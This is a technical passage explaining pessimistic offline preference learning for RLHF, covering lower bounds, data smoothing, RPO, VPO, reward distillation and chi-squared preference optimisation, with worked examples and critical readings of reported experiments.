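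Zhan and colleagues describe their result as the first theoretical separation between offline learning from preferences and from observed rewards. They also prove that when the data do cover trajectories and the largest trajectory ratio is $C$, every algorithm has a worst-case gap of at least order $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$ once $n$ is large, which is close to their upper bound. The enormous ratios for single long responses are therefore a real obstacle, unless the reward class makes it possible to learn about some responses from comparisons of others.

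People could instead compare two possible next steps from the same point. Zhan and colleagues give a greedy algorithm for such data that doesn't use a worst-case reward. The data need to cover only the situations the best policy reaches, but in those situations one of the two compared steps must range over every available option. Zhan and colleagues also assume that people judge a step by how well the best continuation from it would turn out, and that the best step is rarely only slightly better than the rest. Comparisons of whole responses don't provide these labels for individual steps.

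### Comparators that the data do not cover

No algorithm can be guaranteed to match a comparator that the data don't cover. Suppose that F has a known reward of zero, that nobody has compared a new response H with anything, and that the reward class allows H to be worth either 1 or −1. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so an algorithm must give H with the same probability $p$ in both. Compared with the best policy, it loses $1-p$ if H is worth 1 and $p$ if H is worth −1, so it loses at least one half in one of the two cases.

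Pessimism sets $p=0$ and loses 1 if H is good. A coin flip loses at most one half, but it does worse than F whenever H is bad. The pessimistic policy's guarantee does not cover the comparator that always gives H, but the policy never does worse than F. Only new comparisons, or a justified assumption linking H to responses already tested, can reduce the worst-case loss without risking doing worse than F.

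Zhu and colleagues quantify this for comparators that the data cover only poorly. Their construction has many prompts with three responses each. Most comparisons are between the second and third responses, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ involve the first, where $\Lambda$ bounds the coverage term $\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ for the best policy. The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. If the difference is about $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, there are too few comparisons to tell which. Every algorithm therefore has a worst-case gap of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood has the same dependence on coverage, dimension and amount of data, so for linear rewards a better algorithm could improve only the constants.

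### Why these algorithms are hard to run on language models

For a realistic language model, the guarantee can be too weak to constrain anything. Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions from 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter model to 12,288 for GPT-3. With $d=4{,}096$ and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2. If reward differences can reach 5, dividing this by $\gamma\approx0.0066$ gives a radius of about 30 before other constants are included, which is several times the range of rewards. A set calculated for the actual data may be much smaller than this worst case.

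Developers also train the whole network, so $\phi$ changes during training and the reward is not linear in the trained parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term for the reward function's curvature that does not vanish as the data grow. A full ellipsoid over billions of parameters would need a matrix with more than $10^{18}$ entries. A confidence region for the last layer alone needs a much smaller matrix but treats the learned features as fixed.

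The optimisation is also difficult because each change to the policy can change which reward function is worst for it. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a two-level problem in which the reward model's parameters and the policy's depend on each other. Zhan and colleagues call their version "computationally hard in general" and propose replacing the limit on likelihood with a penalty for poor fit, so that alternating gradient steps can train the policy and the reward model. Even the closed form for the ellipsoid gives a single penalty for a policy's average features over all prompts, while PPO needs a score for each response.

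### Smoothing the labels instead

The Berkeley group later tried a substitute that needs less computation. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note that developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data, because its predictions on new comparisons get worse after that. They show that stopping early already favours well-tested responses. If every response starts with the same score, one gradient step moves each score in proportion to that response's wins minus its losses. In the A/B/C example, these totals are 40 for A, −42 for B and 2 for C, so A ranks first. The rule is crude, since a response with 550 wins and 450 losses would outrank one that won all 60 of its comparisons.

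After each training pass, their method moves every label part of the way towards the win probability that the current reward model predicts. For pairs with many comparisons, the predicted probability quickly approaches the observed win rate, while the labels are still close to their original values. For a pair with one comparison, the label drifts towards one half before the reward has moved much, so the two responses keep similar scores.

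A rarely compared response thus keeps a score near its starting point, whereas a lower confidence limit would push it down. Keeping the score there can be enough to stop the response overtaking a well-tested winner, but the score isn't a lower bound on the response's reward. The method also depends on when training stops. In the equations Zhu and colleagues use to analyse a pair of responses, the only equilibrium is a label of one half and a reward difference of zero, so unlimited training would erase even well-supported preferences.

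Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated problems with 10 or 20 possible responses and 60 comparisons. As they relaxed the KL penalty, the policy trained on smoothed labels reached the best reward, while policies based on ordinary and pessimistic maximum likelihood overoptimised. They suggest that pessimism failed because the theory requires a limit on the fitted rewards and the simulation set none. Subtracting a finite width cannot cancel a score that, like C's, grows without limit. This experiment used a single random seed.

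For language models, they used a policy of 125 million parameters and reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and its scores were treated as the true reward. The ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and PPO against them overoptimised within a few thousand steps. With smoothed labels, the true reward kept rising over the steps they ran. They did not run pessimistic maximum likelihood on the language models, so it is unknown how a real worst-case reward would have compared. They attribute the failures they study to random variation in the labels, but acknowledge that bias in the labels may also contribute.

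## From an adversarial reward to a supervised fine-tuning term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way to train on a maximin objective without searching for a new worst reward after every change to the policy. They eliminated the search mathematically, which leaves the DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning term. This term raises the probability of baseline responses, usually the winning responses in the data. They call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). The derivation swaps a maximum with a minimum, which is valid only for some classes of reward functions.

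### Charging for a poor fit

A confidence set excludes every reward function that fits the comparisons too badly. RPO's objective excludes none of them but charges for the poor fit:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\big[V_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

As before, $V_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward minus that of a baseline policy $\mu$, $\mathcal G$ is the class of reward functions, and $\ell(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. The inner minimisation acts as an adversary, choosing a reward function that shrinks the policy's lead over the baseline without fitting the data much worse. The parameter $\eta>0$ sets the trade-off between the two, with a one-point reduction in the lead offsetting an increase of $\eta$ in the data loss.

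The adversary can usually lower the reward of a response that nobody has compared without fitting the preference data any worse, but if it lowers the reward of a response that has won many comparisons, the penalty for the worse fit soon exceeds the gain.

Zhan and colleagues had already suggested replacing the limit on likelihood with a penalty, but they did not work out how many comparisons the penalised version would need. Liu and colleagues gave a bound on that number and added the KL term, which the rest of the derivation requires.

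### Swapping the maximum and the minimum

In the objective above, the reward function can depend on the policy. Suppose that the order is reversed, so that one reward function must serve against all policies and the policy can depend on it:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\;\max_\pi\Big\{\eta\big[V_r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

This order favours the policy, so its value is never lower than that of the original problem. By a theorem Ky Fan proved in 1953, the two values are equal if the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the reward, and the reward class is compact. The objective is always concave in the policy, because average reward is linear in $\pi$ and the KL divergence is convex. It is convex in the reward if $\mathcal G$ is a convex set, meaning that $\mathcal G$ contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear reward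 functions with bounded weights form such a set.

For a fixed reward, the inner maximisation is now the standard KL-penalised problem. Its solution is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the average reward minus the penalty comes to $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]$, where $Z_r$ is the normalising constant. Substituting this leaves a minimisation over reward functions alone:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]+\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

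The change of variables behind DPO removes the constant that nobody can compute. Writing the reward as $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$ makes $\beta\log Z_r$ cancel inside the bracket, which becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It also cancels in $\ell$, which uses only differences in reward. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, its logarithm in the bracket does not affect the minimum. With $s_\theta$ as DPO's implicit score, the loss for a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ is

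$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)= -\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\;-\;\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The sum is the DPO loss and the last term is ordinary imitation of the baseline.

The policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one. When the two orders have the same value, the maximin policy must be a best response to the reward function that solves the swapped problem. The KL penalty makes that best response unique, so the two policies coincide. Without the penalty, they might differ. In the A/B/C example, the worst reward function for the maximin mixture gave A and C the same reward, so every mixture of A and C was a best response to it, not only the maximin mixture.

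The theory requires only that the data cover the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the winning responses as the baseline, and DPO already calculates their log-probabilities, so the extra term adds no computation.

Other developers had arrived at the same kind of loss by trial. Two earlier methods, DPO-Positive and ORPO, both add imitation of winning responses to a preference loss. DPO-Positive addressed a known fault of DPO, which can lower the probability of the winning response as long as the losing response's probability falls faster. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, mention a third method, iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which added imitation to improve performance on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues added a reason to regard the imitation term as pessimism.

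### What the term does to the gradient

For a single pair, let $w=\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is near 1 when the policy orders the pair wrongly and near 0 when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. With the winning responses as baseline, a gradient step on RPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\Big[(w+\eta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

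With $\eta=0$ this is DPO's step, which always points along the difference between the two gradients. Changing $\beta$ alters the step's length, both directly and through $w$, but not its direction. It can therefore shift weight from one pair to another, but it can't add a term that raises the winning response's probability independently of the losing response. The $\eta$ term does this, which changes the step's direction.

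In their main experiments Liu and colleagues set $\eta=0.005$. At the start of training $w$ is one half, so by this formula the added term increases the pull towards the winning response by only 1%. Its share grows as the policy separates the pair. When the difference in implicit scores reaches about 5.3, $w$ has fallen to 0.005 and the two pulls are equal, and beyond that the pull from imitation is stronger.

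### One comparison and three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example with no prompt and three responses, here called good, fair and poor. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data are one comparison, in which good beat fair.

Because the reference probabilities of good and fair are equal, the DPO loss is

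$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(\text{fair})}{\pi(\text{good})}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $\pi(\text{fair})=0$ and $\pi(\text{good})>0$, so it does not determine how to divide the probability between good and poor. One solution gives each of them half the time. Its average true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675, even though the only comparison was labelled correctly. RPO adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(\text{good})$ to the loss. For any positive $\eta$, the only solution is then to give good every time.

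Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this failure in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Suppose that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability freely. Then a policy minimises the DPO loss if the probability of every losing response goes to zero while every winning response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can end up on responses that are not in the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but does not change where training ends. The assumptions are more realistic than they look, because preference datasets often have one label per pair and the policies have billions of parameters.

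The three-response example also shows a weakness of RPO. With these rewards, the fair response would have won the comparison 38% of the time, and RPO would then have always given that response, for a reward of 0.5. Averaged over both outcomes, RPO's true reward is 0.81, so it beats the reference policy on average but not reliably. Because the example puts no limit on rewards, the adversary can make any departure from the baseline look arbitrarily bad. The best policy against it is therefore to always give the winning response, even after only one comparison.

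The effect of $\eta$ is easier to see in the A/B/C example, where C owed its inflated score to two lucky wins. The winning responses are A 69% of the time, B 29% and C 2%. With $\beta=1$, minimising the RPO loss over all policies gives:

| Weight $\eta$ | Implied reward of C above B | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with rewards limited to 5 | 5.0 | 47% | −0.09 |
| 0.005 | 3.4 | 15% | 0.37 |
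| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4% | 0.53 |
| Very large (copies the winners) | 1.2 | 2% | 0.56 |

Even a small $\eta$ keeps C's reward finite without an imposed limit. But C's reward stays above B's throughout, whereas a lower confidence limit put it below. At $\eta=0.005$ the policy is still slightly worse than the reference policy, whose true reward is 0.41. The best result comes from ignoring the preference loss and copying the winners, so imitation accounts for most of the improvement in this example.

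### The theorem and its coverage coefficient

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the original maximin policy. They assume that the true reward function is in the class $\mathcal G$ and that every reward lies between 0 and $R$. They set $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and make $\eta$ shrink at the same rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality gap against any comparator policy $\pi$ then satisfies

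$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(\mathcal C(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt n},\qquad \iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ again measures the size of the reward class, and $\mathcal C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, which carries accuracy on the compared pairs over to the comparator. The ratio

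$$\sup_{x,\,y,\,y'}\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)}{P_{\text{data}}(x,y,y')}$$

is an upper bound for this coefficient, where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts.

This condition depends on which responses are compared with each other. Suppose half the comparisons are between J and K, and the other half are between L and M. All four responses then appear equally often, but if the baseline is J and the comparator is L, no chain of comparisons connects them. Adding the same amount, however large, to the rewards of L and M leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the coefficient is infinite for a flexible reward class. Comparing K with L some of the time would make it finite.

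Data from a single model usually avoid this problem. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, a response's share of the wins is at most twice its probability under that policy. Using the winners as the baseline then contributes at most a factor of 2 to the ratio above, and the rest depends on how well the reference policy covers the comparator. This argument does not apply to the many datasets that contain answers from several other models.

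The proof differs from the one for confidence sets only in that it weighs the adversary's undervaluation of the comparator against a penalty for misfit. Let $\Delta$ be a reward function's root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, and $\kappa$ a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid. The undervaluation is at most $\mathcal C(\pi)\Delta$, and the penalty, in units of reward, is at least $2\kappa^2\Delta^2/\eta$. The first bound grows linearly in $\Delta$ and the second quadratically, so the undervaluation minus the penalty is at most $\mathcal C(\pi)^2\eta/(8\kappa^2)$. Random variation in the labels adds a second term, $3\iota^2/(\eta n)$. Decreasing $\eta$ reduces the first term and increases the second, and an $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ balances them. The coefficient $\mathcal C(\pi)$ is squared because $\eta$ cannot be tuned to a comparator that is not specified in advance.

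With $R=5$, $\mathcal C(\pi)=2$, $\iota=1$ and the KL term ignored, the bound is about $68{,}400/\sqrt n$, so guaranteeing a gap below 1 requires about 4.7 billion comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons, the bound is 279, but the gap can never exceed 5. Even these figures are low, because $\iota=1$ corresponds to a tiny reward class.

Much of this number comes from one loose step in the proof. The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is at least 0.0066 for differences of up to 5. The proof minimises the two factors separately, although they are never small at the same time, and gets $\kappa=1/(1+e^5)^2\approx0.000045$. Using the true minimum slope would reduce the 4.7 billion to a few hundred thousand. That is feasible, but the requirement grows with $\iota^2$, so a realistic value of $\iota$ would raise it again.

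The theorem therefore cannot certify a particular trained model, but it does show that single-policy coverage is enough. If the data cover a fixed comparator, the gap falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

The theorem is also of little help in choosing $\eta$. With $R=5$, $\iota=1$ and 60,000 comparisons, its $\eta$ is about one millionth, thousands of times smaller than the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues chose by checking performance on held-out data.

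They extend the guarantee to new prompts, but this weakens it by another factor, the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in use to its probability in training. They argue that this factor is moderate for their benchmarks because the benchmark prompts overlap with the training prompts in plots that reduce numerical representations of the prompts from 1,536 dimensions to two. The ratio could still be very large, since the prompts could differ in ways that two dimensions don't show.

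### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by retraining two versions of Zephyr, a family of open chat models with about 7 billion parameters whose developers had trained them with DPO. One version starts from Mistral 7B and uses preference data from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other starts from Google's Gemma 7B and uses a mixture of about 7,000 examples. For each version, they trained one model with DPO and one with RPO, keeping the other settings the same.

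During training, the winning responses had higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less overoptimisation, because a model that overrates a poor response must take probability from other responses. But RPO's loss directly rewards higher log-probabilities for the winning responses, so they would rise whether or not the model's answers improved.

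Judgements of the answers themselves are more informative. GPT-4 judged which of two answers to a prompt was better, using 200 held-out prompts, and 150 comparisons remained after unusable verdicts were discarded. RPO beat DPO in 56% of comparisons in the Mistral series and 54% in the Gemma series. With 150 comparisons, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the 95% intervals run from about 48% to 64% and from 46% to 62%. Even if the two series are pooled, the interval around 55% includes an even split. Both methods clearly beat the reference model, with RPO winning 79% of comparisons against it and DPO 77% in the Mistral series.

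The experiments also used two public benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Benchmark | Series | Reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
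| MT-Bench score | Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | Mistral | 4.69% | 17.27% | 21.01% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | Gemma | 4.61% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mistral | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Gemma | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO beats DPO in every row, but usually by a small margin. With 805 questions, the difference between two win rates of this size has a standard error of about 2 points, or somewhat less if both models tend to succeed on the same questions. RPO's 3.7-point lead with Mistral is therefore suggestive, and its 0.2-point lead with Gemma is indistinguishable from zero. The settings list a single random seed, so this standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

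Another experiment on the Gemma series used a stronger version of the term, with a weight of 0.2 and the log-probability averaged over the tokens of the winning response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RPO solved 49.9%, while DPO solved 45.3%, no better than the reference model. On the easier part of a science exam benchmark, RPO scored 79.1% and DPO 75.7%. The two methods were level on the harder part and on basic Python programming, but RPO led by 2.4 points on a stricter version of the programming test. The gain in mathematics is among the paper's largest differences between the two methods. Plain imitation ought to help most in mathematics, because a winning answer is often a correct worked solution.

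These experiments do not separate the effect of pessimism from the ordinary benefits of more supervised training on good answers. Separating them would require measuring true reward throughout training, or comparing against the same supervised training applied before or after DPO.

### The same term with its sign reversed

Mei and colleagues reached nearly the same loss from the opposite end. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), begins with the reward model. Let $J^\star(r)$ be the highest KL-penalised value that any policy can achieve under the reward function $r$. With a fixed dataset, VPO minimises

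$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)+\alpha J^\star(r),$$

so that among reward functions that fit about equally well it selects one that promises little. To settle the arbitrary shift in rewards, Mei and colleagues require that the average reward of a fixed "calibration policy" be zero. This policy does the job of RPO's baseline. The same algebra turns the objective into the DPO loss plus $\alpha\beta$ times the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the calibration policy's responses.

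When developers can collect new comparisons, VPO subtracts $\alpha J^\star(r)$ instead. The reward model then tends towards higher estimates, and the extra term pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's responses. This change of sign replaces pessimism with the optimism that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to explore.

Fisch and colleagues identified the same problem with DPO but addressed it differently. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit the policy by squared error so that the difference between its implicit scores for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. They call this reward distillation. The targets are finite, so the policy has no incentive to drive a losing response's probability to zero. Developers can compute the reward model's scores once, before training the policy, and the pairs used for distillation need no human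 labels.

The policy still inherits the reward model's errors. The pessimistic version therefore uses a family of reward models and maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across it, which Fisch and colleagues show is equivalent to adding a KL penalty to the distillation loss. The family needs to include at least one model that reasonably approximates the true preferences. In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased, especially in the pessimistic version. These experiments test pessimism more directly than the Zephyr results do, because the experimenters controlled the bias in the data.

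### When the swap fails

The theorem for the maximin policy holds for any reward class that meets its assumptions, even if the class isn't convex. RPO's loss comes from the problem with the maximum and minimum swapped, and Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, minimizing this loss can fail on data that would still yield a good maximin policy.

A simplified version of their counterexample has one prompt and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses, X and Y, with probability $1/(2n)$, and a filler response otherwise. The reward class contains two functions, which both give the safe response 0.5 and the filler 0. The true reward function gives X 1 and Y 0, and the other does the reverse.

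For large $n$, the probability that neither X nor Y appears in the data is about 13.5%. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. Because they are mirror images, the inner maximum is also the same for both, so they tie in the swapped problem. If the wrong function is chosen, the policy is the best response to a reward of 1 for Y. With $n=1{,}000$ and the theorem's setting of $\beta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.032$, that policy gives Y more than 99.9% of the time and earns a true reward of about zero. A comparator that always gives the safe response earns 0.5, and the data cover it well, with a coverage coefficient of 2.

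The maximin policy does much better on the same data. Its value is the lower of the two possible rewards, so betting on either X or Y is unattractive, and it gives the safe response 99.8% of the time. The two methods differ here only because the class lacks the average of the two functions. If the class contained that average, which gives a reward of 0.5 to both X and Y, the swapped problem would select it and arrive at the same policy.

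Imitating the winning responses instead of the reference policy's responses would not break the tie, because neither X nor Y is a winning response and the two candidate policies give every other response the same probability.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy away from Y and closer to the reference. Huang and colleagues rule out this fix by adding a second prompt, on which a policy close to the reference performs poorly. If $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, the gap on the combined example is still at least of order $1/\log n$, which shrinks far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. No choice of $\beta$ therefore achieves the rate in the theorem.

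The counterexample does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues. They assume convexity, or a slightly weaker property with the same effect, when they extend the guarantee from the maximin policy to RPO. The counterexample uses a class of two functions, which violates this assumption, and shows that the assumption cannot simply be dropped. Mei and colleagues prove their guarantees for linear rewards, which satisfy the assumption.

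Language models are unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly. The average of two reward functions corresponds to the geometric mean of their policies, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, so the policy class would have to contain this mean for every pair of its members. A fixed-size network that generates one token at a time generally cannot represent the geometric mean of two others over whole responses. The claim that the fine-tuning term "provably mitigates overoptimization" therefore holds for an idealised reward class, not for the models in the experiments.

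It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The counterexample relies on a class of only two functions and on ties being broken unfavorably, while a large network can represent many reward functions, including good approximations to many averages. Training might find one of these, but nobody has shown that it does, so the case for RPO on language models rests on measured results, most of which are small.

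The exploratory version of the loss, with its sign reversed, does not have this problem. Huang and colleagues point to a proof that it works for general policy classes without convexity, and call the contrast "somewhat surprising". At least part of the contrast arises because optimism maximises over both policies and reward functions, and the order of two maximisations can always be swapped. Pessimism combines a maximum with a minimum, and their order cannot always be swapped without changing the result.

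Another way to avoid the convexity assumption is to keep the adversarial reward and train the policy against it. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), by Ji, Kulkarni, Wang and Xie, does this through self-play, with a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues point out that the method must solve a DPO-like problem about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, or roughly 100 times for an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants. They add that it needs an unusual form of realisability: for every policy $\pi$ in the class, the class must contain the policy proportional to $\pi\exp(-r/\beta)$, which shifts probability away from the responses with the highest rewards. Their own method uses a single loss of the same form as DPO's, but replaces the KL penalty with a stricter one based on the chi-squared divergence.

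## Divergence penalties: why KL is too weak and what chi-squared adds

RLHF already penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy, whose responses the comparisons cover best. This penalty would be a form of pessimism if it always grew at least as fast as the proxy reward's possible error on the policy's responses. Huang and colleagues show that the KL divergence grows far too slowly for this, while the chi-squared divergence grows at the right rate. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO.

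### What each penalty charges for a rare response

A policy that always gives the same response has KL divergence $\log(1/q)$ from the reference policy and coverage coefficient $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of that response under the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses.

| Reference probability $q$ | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible reward error |
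|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | $10\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 100,000 | $316\,\varepsilon$ |
| $2^{-100}$ (100 tokens, each with probability one half) | 69 | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{15}\,\varepsilon$ |

The last column is $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound that makes the coverage coefficient useful. Without a limit on the rewards, this bound can't be improved, because a proxy reward whose error on each response is proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reaches it exactly.

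A penalised score is pessimistic if it never exceeds the true reward, so the penalty has to be at least $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. A multiple of the coverage coefficient achieves this up to a constant. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}\;\le\;\beta\,C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. The constant $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy scores highest. No fixed multiple of the KL divergence works in the same way. In the first row of the table, a multiple of $2.2\,\varepsilon$ would be enough, but the second row needs $27\,\varepsilon$ and the third more than $10^{13}\,\varepsilon$.

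The three-line argument for pessimism now gives a guarantee. If $\hat\pi$ maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta C^\pi$, then for every comparator policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}+\beta\,C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from constraining the policy, and the third is the overestimation that remains despite the penalty. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C^\pi})$ balances them and gives a gap of at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. This bound doesn't depend on the coverage of $\hat\pi$, so single-policy coverage is enough.

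### From the penalty to a loss

Developers could fit a reward model and run PPO with this penalty, and Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of that procedure. To avoid the separate reward model, they look for a change of variables like DPO's. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

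For one prompt, the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a response grows linearly with its reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. But every response with a reward below $\lambda$ gets probability zero, and nobody can then work out its reward from the policy. DPO's change of variables depends on recovering the reward in this way.

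Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping the KL penalty alongside the new one. The derivative of the combined penalty, up to a constant, gives the link function

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x).$$

As $z$ approaches zero, $\log z$ falls without limit, so every response keeps some probability and has a definite reward. The term $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry likelihood, as it does in DPO. With $z_w$ and $z_l$ as the probability ratios of the winning and losing responses, χPO minimises

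$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_{w,i})-\beta\phi(z_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

Replacing $\phi(z)$ with $\log z$ and removing the clipping gives DPO. The clipping limits each difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible true reward. This stops a few pairs with enormous ratios from dominating the fit, and it never distorts a correct estimate because true differences never exceed $R$.

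The KL term is needed only for the change of variables. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term's weight can be anything above zero, up to the weight of the chi-squared term, with almost no effect on the guarantee. The version with a separate reward model doesn't need the KL term.

The extra $z$ lets a policy raise a response's implicit reward with a smaller increase in its probability. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a response starts at its reference probability. To raise its implicit reward by 1, DPO has to multiply that probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while χPO has to multiply it by only about 8.8, since $\phi(8.8)\approx 11$ and $\phi(1)=1$. For responses that become rarer, $\log z$ dominates and the two methods behave similarly.

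### The guarantee and the choice of β

The theorem assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R$. It also requires realisability: the policy class $\Pi$ must contain the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty. Finally, no policy in the class may have implicit rewards that differ by more than $V$ between two responses to the same prompt. Unlike the guarantee for RPO, the theorem needs no convexity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparator policy at once and up to constant factors,

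$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

This bound has the same three parts as the simple bound above, with the statistical error written out. The proof adds a lemma that links the loss to the penalised objective. The lemma shows that every policy with positive probabilities is optimal under the combined penalty when the reward is its own implicit reward. Fitting the comparisons makes the trained policy's implicit reward accurate on the reference policy's responses, so the pessimism argument applies to the trained policy.

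The best $\beta$ for a given comparator is proportional to $1/\sqrt{C^\pi n}$, and it reduces the bound to its first term. But nobody knows the coverage coefficient of the best comparator before training. A $\beta$ set without it still gives a guarantee for every comparator, but the bound grows with $C^\pi$ instead of its square root. For a comparator with a coefficient of 100, this makes the guarantee ten times weaker. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed reward class some single $\beta$ achieves the better rate against all comparators, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to find this $\beta$ from data.

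The bound's constants are even looser than RPO's. With $R=5$, $V=10$, a coefficient of 2 and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=1$, the full version falls below 1 only after about 450 trillion comparisons.

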